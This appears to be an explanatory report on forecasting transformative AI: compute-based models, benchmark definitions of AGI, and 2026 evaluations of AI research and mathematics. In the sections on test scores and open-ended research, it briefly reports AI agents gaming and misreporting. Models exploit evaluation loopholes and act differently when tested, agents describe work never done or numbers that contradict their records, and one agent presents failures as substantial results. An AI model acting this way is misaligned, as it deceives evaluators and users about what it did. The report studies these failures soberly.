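| 200,000 tokens | 7 × 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10³⁷ |

Epoch AI estimates that a typical paper has about 5,600 tokens, but the model uses an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000. Length and slowdown affect the requirement only through their ratio, so a judge with a tenth of the slowdown raises it as much as a text ten times longer.

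Barnett calibrated the slowdown by asking how much text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thinks it could write a coherent tweet but not a short blog post would put the slowdown between 10 and 50. From this, Barnett derived a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper limit of about 10⁴⁰.

### From compute to a date

Liu estimated that a model able to write a convincing 4,000-word paper would need about 2 billion times GPT-4's compute, which would cost 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first general intelligence would not simply be a scaled-up GPT. Liu did not account for improvements in hardware and algorithms, which Barnett and Besiroglu include.

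Epoch AI's version runs many simulations. Each one draws a compute requirement at random from the range of estimates, then projects three inputs forward:

- Spending on the largest training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows about 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, until it nears a maximum share of world output.
- Hardware delivers more operations per dollar.
- Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, by a factor of about 2.5 a year before adjustments, up to a limit.

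Transformative AI arrives in the first year when the three together meet the requirement. Epoch AI also gives less weight to low requirements, because such AI had not appeared at 10²⁵ operations. It then shrinks the requirements' distance from 10²⁵ by two sevenths on a logarithmic scale, because it regards them as upper bounds. For example, 10³² becomes 10³⁰.

The result is a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029, and a 90 percent chance by 2084. Epoch AI presents this as an extrapolation of past trends, not as its researchers' overall view.

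Because training compute and algorithms are improving quickly, a huge range of compute requirements corresponds to a fairly narrow range of dates. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold a year, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would reach the equivalent of 10³⁰ in under five years and 10³⁵ in a little over nine. The long tail of late dates comes from simulations in which growth slows before the required compute is reached.

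### How far the date moves

The starting medians in this table differ because researchers have changed the inputs in several versions of the model. The first four rows come from Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024). The last two come from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which uses predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Change | Original median | New median |
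|---|---|---|
| Text must pass at ten times the length | 2033 | 2057 |
| Slowdown of 5 to 100, instead of 7 to 433 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Slowdown of 2 to 5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| Refitted Chinchilla constants | 2054 | 2044 |
| Experts' forecasts of spending and algorithms | 2036 | 2052 |
| Forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | 2036 | 2065 |

The refit changed all five constants and raised the token exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. This cut the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations and moved the forecast date a decade earlier.

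At twelvefold growth a year, the extra compute needed for a text ten times longer would delay the forecast by only about six years. The median moved by 24 years because spending and algorithmic progress approach their limits in many simulations. Shortening the text has less effect because the model already assumes that transformative AI hadn't arrived by the time of the forecast.

The tournament's superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending covers much more than one training run, but its growth makes the superforecasters' estimate look implausible.

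Even with the superforecasters' own inputs, the model produced a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 3.75 percent. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the tournament defined transformative AI by a jump in world economic growth. But the gap suggests that most of the disagreement is about whether meeting the compute requirement would transform the economy, and changing the model's inputs can't settle that.

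### Why call it an upper bound?

A model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. Chess programs beat every human, but an expert can easily recognise their moves. Similarly, a judge of scientific papers might recognise the model's by their punctuation, which doesn't affect the quality of the science. Training a model until even these differences vanish uses compute that a developer could spend on something more useful.

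Imitation is also an unusually hard way to produce a paper. A scientist writes drafts, tries calculations and deletes mistakes, while a model that imitates the finished text has to get each token right in order. A model that can work through the problem before writing may need far less training.

*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023), written for Epoch AI, describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The bound holds only if the scaling law continues and the assumptions about language and judges are roughly right. Otherwise, the true requirement could be higher than the estimate.

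### Rare mistakes

Sempere's most important criticism concerns models that are nearly always convincing but occasionally make a revealing error. Suppose a model writes exactly like a scientist except at one crucial plus or minus sign in each 5,000-token paper, which the scientist always gets right and the model gets right half the time. This adds 0.69 nats of loss at that token, or an average of 0.00014 nats per token. The formula implies that an ideal judge would need about 17,000 tokens, or more than three papers, to reach odds of 10 to 1. But half the model's papers are wrong, and a judge who checks the sign can identify each wrong one immediately.

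Barnett's principle holds in this example, because the defect makes the model detectable. But the defect barely changes average loss, so a compute estimate based on average loss could be too low for work in which a single mistake ruins the result.

Sempere also doubts that human judges are just slow versions of ideal ones. People sometimes take evidence to support the opposite of what it does, and a judge who knew about the slowdown could learn to correct for it. Sempere still considers the assumptions reasonable approximations and recommended publishing the work.

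### Is writing the paper the same as doing the research?

Several readers objected to Barnett that science requires experiments, which a model may not learn to do from reading text. An important new paper also differs from everything written before it, so a model might learn to produce convincing papers that only restate known results. And a short equation can take far more thought than its length suggests, so a paper's length may be the wrong threshold.

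Barnett replied that producing a good paper involves forming and testing hypotheses, so a model that reliably produced such papers would have to do this in some form. On novelty, Barnett pointed out that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems. But Barnett agreed that the method mainly estimates when models will reason reliably over long texts, and that it's questionable to assume such models would quickly transform the economy.

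The strongest models of 2026 prove substantive new theorems, which supports the earlier reply on novelty. The objection about experiments is harder to answer, because a proof doesn't depend on laboratory results.

### Extrapolating across ten orders of magnitude

A requirement of 10³⁴ operations is about 17 billion times Chinchilla's compute. The successful loss forecasts by Marin and OpenAI extrapolated over factors of 300 and about 10,000 in compute. The Chinchilla law also describes general web text, and Barnett had no equivalent law for scientific papers. Training on more web text could keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at science.

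Uncertainty about the floor, E, is a further problem. To pass at 20,000 tokens with a slowdown of 50, a model's loss must come within 0.006 nats of E, but the refit's standard error on E is 0.03 nats, five times as large. Even someone who knew the model's loss exactly couldn't tell whether it had reached the target.

This also makes it impossible to apply the method to the losses Pachocki published for OpenAI's models. The latest loss is 0.732, but OpenAI has not published a floor for that sample of code. A human judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 3,600 tokens to recognise the model's code if the floor were 0.70, but only about 870 if it were 0.60. Pachocki based his own thresholds on what earlier models could do at each loss.

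The supply of text is another constraint. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) presents a debate between a sceptic and a believer in scaling. The sceptic assumed an AI scientist would need 10³⁵ operations, which meant 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. At 20 tokens per parameter, Epoch AI's later estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens reduces the gap to a factor of about 2,000, which is still far too large for a developer to close by collecting more text.

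The believer expected models to generate much of their own training material through reinforcement learning. The sceptic replied that nobody had shown this could increase a model's underlying abilities. Patel gave 70 percent odds that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce general intelligence by 2040.

### What had happened by late 2026

The believer's expectation about reinforcement learning has held up better. The loss curve that the Direct Approach extends leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. When Patel wrote, GPT-4 solved 1.7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench. Two years later, the best models solved about 81 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of those problems.

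Individual training runs seem to have grown more slowly than assumed in the model. If spending on a run tripled each year from $61 million, it would reach about $1.6 billion in 2026, enough for roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations even at 2023 prices. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶.

If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁷ with the 2022 algorithms that Barnett assumed. That is less than a hundredth of the low end of the central estimate. With a slowdown of 50, the formula predicts that such a model could write about 2,000 tokens before a judge recognised the text as machine-written, or 4,000 with the refitted constants. Yet the best models of 2026 can reportedly finish software tasks that take a person a week. They became useful for long, difficult work well before the formula predicts that their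 writing would be indistinguishable from a person's. This is consistent with the formula, which gives an upper bound on the compute needed.

Transformative AI, as Epoch AI defines it, hasn't arrived. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This doesn't count much against a forecast that gave a 10 percent chance by 2025 and 57 percent by 2030. The forecast would clearly fail if a model trained with the required compute still couldn't do the work, but current training runs are much too small to test that.

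## What benchmark gains say about general intelligence

Most forecasters use benchmarks, which the Direct Approach avoids, and treat a rise in scores as a rise in general intelligence. This is only safe if three conditions hold. First, the tests have to sample the abilities the forecaster cares about. If a model's average over ten benchmarks rises from 60 to 80 percent, but all ten test mathematics and programming, the average is little evidence of whether the model could run a project or deal with an angry customer. Second, the gain has to carry over to tasks outside the tests, which it may not do if the developer trained the model on very similar questions. Third, gains have to measure the same abilities at the top of the scale as lower down. If the easier questions require factual knowledge and the remaining ones require long planning, a rise from 80 to 100 percent measures a different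 ability than the rise from 60 to 80 did.

### The same scores under different definitions

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests, and gave each one up to 10 points:

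| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

With a simple total, a model can make up for having no long-term memory by being good at mathematics. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions deserves the credit. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

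$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here, s is the score on each ability, and p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest abilities. The next table applies the formula to GPT-5's scores and to a case Fourati also considers, in which only long-term memory storage changes, rising from 0 to 30 percent.

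| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-5 | With memory storage at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 57 percent | 60 percent |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 15 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 49 |
| Weakest ability only | 0 | 30 |

The same improvement counts as 3 points under one rule and 49 under another. Fourati's own figures for GPT-5 in the first two rows are a point higher. The 15 percent isn't very meaningful, because it depends on the number used in place of zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. Replacing them with a thousandth would have given 31 percent.

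Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which puts GPT-4 at 7 percent and GPT-5 at 24 percent. A straight line through the two models' ordinary averages reaches 100 percent in early 2029, while a line through Fourati's measure reaches it in 2036. A line through the scores for the weakest ability never reaches it, because both models scored zero on memory storage. Two models are far too few for a real forecast, but these results differ only because the same test scores are combined in different ways.

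Many forecasters use an economic definition instead. Sarma and colleagues, for example, require human-level performance on most economically valuable work. A system might meet that standard despite poor hearing, or fail it for lack of professional expertise despite having all ten of an educated adult's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't predict automation. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

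GPT-6 Astra is close to the target on some of these definitions and well short on others. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, collects its scores:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn how unfamiliar environments work | 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the software |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6 |
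| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3 |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office processes | 41.4 |

When OpenAI released the model, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that general intelligence had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The team behind ARC-AGI-3 said it was not claiming the model was generally intelligent.

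Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the wording of a survey question can move the median date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also find that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

### Is there one general factor?

The choice of definition would matter less if all abilities improved together, because a good test of one would then track the others. This is partly true of people. As Fourati notes, people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the shared part the general factor, or g.

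AI models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. The Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for each model's scores on dozens of benchmarks with a single number, which would work badly if models that were good at one kind of task were often poor at others. Ho and colleagues' version of the index also closely tracked METR's time horizons.

But people and models differ for different reasons. Later models usually have more compute, better text and better training methods, and these inputs raise many scores at once. Here are six invented models from three generations:

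| Generation | Model | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 40 |
| | B | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 60 |
| | D | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | E | 70 | 80 |
| | F | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between coding and writing across all six models is 0.83, as a strong general factor would produce, but it comes entirely from inputs that improved between generations. Within every generation, the model that is better at coding is worse at writing. If a developer finds a way to improve coding alone, a forecaster who predicts writing from coding will be badly wrong.

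Reinforcement learning may be a change of this kind, since it works best where a program can check the answer. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose by 6 points out of 10 in mathematics and 7 in reasoning, but didn't change in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Comparing two models can't establish how strongly abilities correlate, and a test on which both score zero can't detect small gains. Still, the pattern is hard to explain with a single factor that raises all abilities. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures centred on programming and mathematics but not on a fourth test, which is also consistent with an effect of reinforcement learning.

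A common factor in benchmark scores is useful for summarising past models, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting an untested ability to improve as fast as the tested ones, especially just after developers change how they train models.

### From test scores to real work

Test questions can leak into training text, which researchers call contamination. Sarma and colleagues report documented cases across widely used benchmarks. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the benchmark. It scores 55 percent. If more answers leak and the next model memorises three tenths, it scores 65 percent with no more ability. Contamination inflates scores somewhat even when it is constant, and when it grows from one model to the next it also creates a false trend.

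Developers can overfit to a test without seeing its questions. If they try many changes and keep the ones that raise a benchmark score, some of those changes will help only with that benchmark's style of question. Sarma and colleagues recommend using tests that add new questions every month, and keeping some sets of questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that exploits a loophole can be scored as succeeding at a task it failed. Recognising a test can raise or lower the score, depending on how the model responds.

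Results from real work avoid some of these problems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for research tasks its staff delegated to AI agents. Without human help, the agents finished 46 percent of jobs lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

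These figures imply that the agents have about an even chance of succeeding at a real research job of roughly three hours. Published time horizons for GPT-6 Astra are several times longer. This ratio is very rough because the tasks and standards of success differ, but it agrees in direction with Naam's comparison of converted horizons with companies' internal figures. A single average would also hide the spread between 79 and 25 percent.

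Two case studies from 2026 gave opposite results. The paper *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes an agent that was asked to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, in part because the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too freely. An app store has fairly clear rules for accepting apps, but nobody can list in advance every decision a shop manager will face.

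### Tasks that a program can't check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if a program or a simple rule can check whether the model succeeded, as with proving a stated theorem or making a program run faster. Open-ended tasks include deciding which question is worth studying or whether the evidence is good enough.

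The main evidence they cite comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling a chatbot's personality and the other about detecting faults in a type of neural network. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the same question.

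They preferred this to ordinary peer review because peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

The agent did all the engineering without help. Its papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Originality was their best category, and the agent's initial ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But it tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, found that they failed, and presented the failures as substantial results. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. It finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

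Two graded papers are too few to give a reliable success rate. The graders also knew an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* story, some experts thought software with tighter controls would fix some of the failures. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

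*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports similar weaknesses. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up to a paper and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine leading agents then wrote 15 papers each, on subjects such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met every condition. This strict rule can hide a lot of partial success, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

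Epoch AI's InnovationEval is harder to place on one side of the divide. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. The agents could measure whether their methods worked, so the main difficulty was finding a good idea. The test covers only one invention, and another might have been easier to match.

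This is good evidence of a gap in the summer and autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing that would require running the same open-ended test on several generations of models. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study of the two NeurIPS papers, so their argument and its main evidence are not independent. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could show whether open-ended performance is improving more slowly or started improving later.

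### Solving problems that no benchmark contained

The strongest evidence that scores understate ability comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs how primes are distributed. Many mathematicians consider it the most important problem in their field.

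The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. They checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof.

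The reported AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a series of other results. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May, OpenAI's September proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and hundreds of further solutions in October. Also in October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through that proof and understood it.

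No benchmark contained these problems, and scores on a saturated test like FrontierMath Tier 4 can't rise to reflect such results. Developers couldn't have trained on the answers, because nobody had them.

Results differ in how much of the credit belongs to the model alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises reporting that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, though they are individually less famous than the Riemann proof, which shows what an expert and a model can do together.

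De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, which the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't yet do. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the length of a written version at 60,000 pages, after first joking that it was more than 250,000. The objection matters a great deal for what mathematicians get out of the proof, but less for forecasting, because an unreadable proof still shows that the system can find a correct and extremely difficult argument. The objection does suggest that finding an argument and explaining it are separate skills.

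### What mathematics shows about other work

These proofs show more than originality. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so the work also required combining ideas from many places and keeping a very long argument consistent. Those skills would be useful in law, engineering or biology.

Mathematics has the unusual advantage of checkers like Lean, which almost never accept a wrong proof. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is good. With a perfect checker, a model can make thousands of attempts and keep only the good ones. Now suppose an imperfect judge accepts 90 percent of good attempts and 1 percent of bad ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 90 good ones and 999 bad ones, so only about 8 percent of the accepted work is good. More attempts produce more good work, but they don't raise that percentage.

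Success in mathematics should therefore carry over best to other work that can be checked easily and reliably, such as proving that software is secure or designing faster algorithms. It is weaker evidence of the ability to run a company, where feedback is slow and there may be only one chance to get each decision right.

Poor checking doesn't explain every failure in open-ended work, however. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human authors and never recommended accepting the papers. The agent responded by adding caveats when it should have changed the research. If developers can train that habit away, the gap could close faster than we would expect from the shortage of perfect checkers.

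Mathematicians had also chosen the question and stated it precisely long before Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and they agreed on what would count as an answer. A scientist usually has to choose the question and decide what would answer it.

Low scores can mislead forecasters too. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks AI can already partly do and badly for tasks it can't do at all. For example, a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng left out question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, all major abilities by 2025. A forecaster who extended the trends in that table would have missed most of the progress that followed.

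For such tasks Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that about 10²⁴ operations are enough to learn them with the right algorithm. Erdil puts the computation needed to find that algorithm somewhere between the 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations already spent and a limit of 10⁴⁵ for evolution, with every tenfold step equally likely. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 steps. That gives a chance of about 20 percent of finding the algorithm, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the argument. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every step is equally likely, so it is a rough illustration. But Erdil also predicted that scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than most economists thought, and AI's work in mathematics in 2026 supports that.

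### Learning and reliability

Both sides of this dispute can accept the scores and still disagree about whether a model could do a whole job. An employee remembers last month's mistakes and stays dependable over a long project. Most benchmarks test separate tasks, so a model can do very well on them without either ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of long-term memory storage include remembering the gist of a story and following a user's corrections later without a reminder. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. GPT-6 Astra can learn within a task, and Huxiu reports that it invented a notation for the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. But it discarded the notation afterwards, so it carried nothing over from one task to the next.

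Whether notes and searchable files solve this depends partly on the definition. Reynolds thinks models with large context windows or retrieval only "fake persistence". An employer, or a forecaster with an economic definition, has less reason to care where the memory is stored. They care whether the system does the job better in its sixth month than in its first. Testing that would mean following one system through the same job for months, and the research experiments above lasted days.

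Reliability is easier to measure. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra could handle tasks of about 12 hours with a 50 percent chance of success, but only 70 minutes with an 80 percent chance. Since GPT-5, a year earlier, the 50 percent figure had grown more than fivefold and the 80 percent figure less than threefold. (METR changed its tasks in between, so this comparison is approximate, and both figures predate the working-week horizon reported in November.)

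An S-shaped curve fitted to the two September points yields an estimate that GPT-6 Astra has a 95 percent chance of success only on tasks of about five minutes. The estimate is fragile because, at such high success rates, a few faulty test questions can account for most of the failures. But a company that needs work to be right 19 times out of 20 can rely on the model only for tasks much closer to five minutes than to 12 hours, unless it can check the results cheaply.
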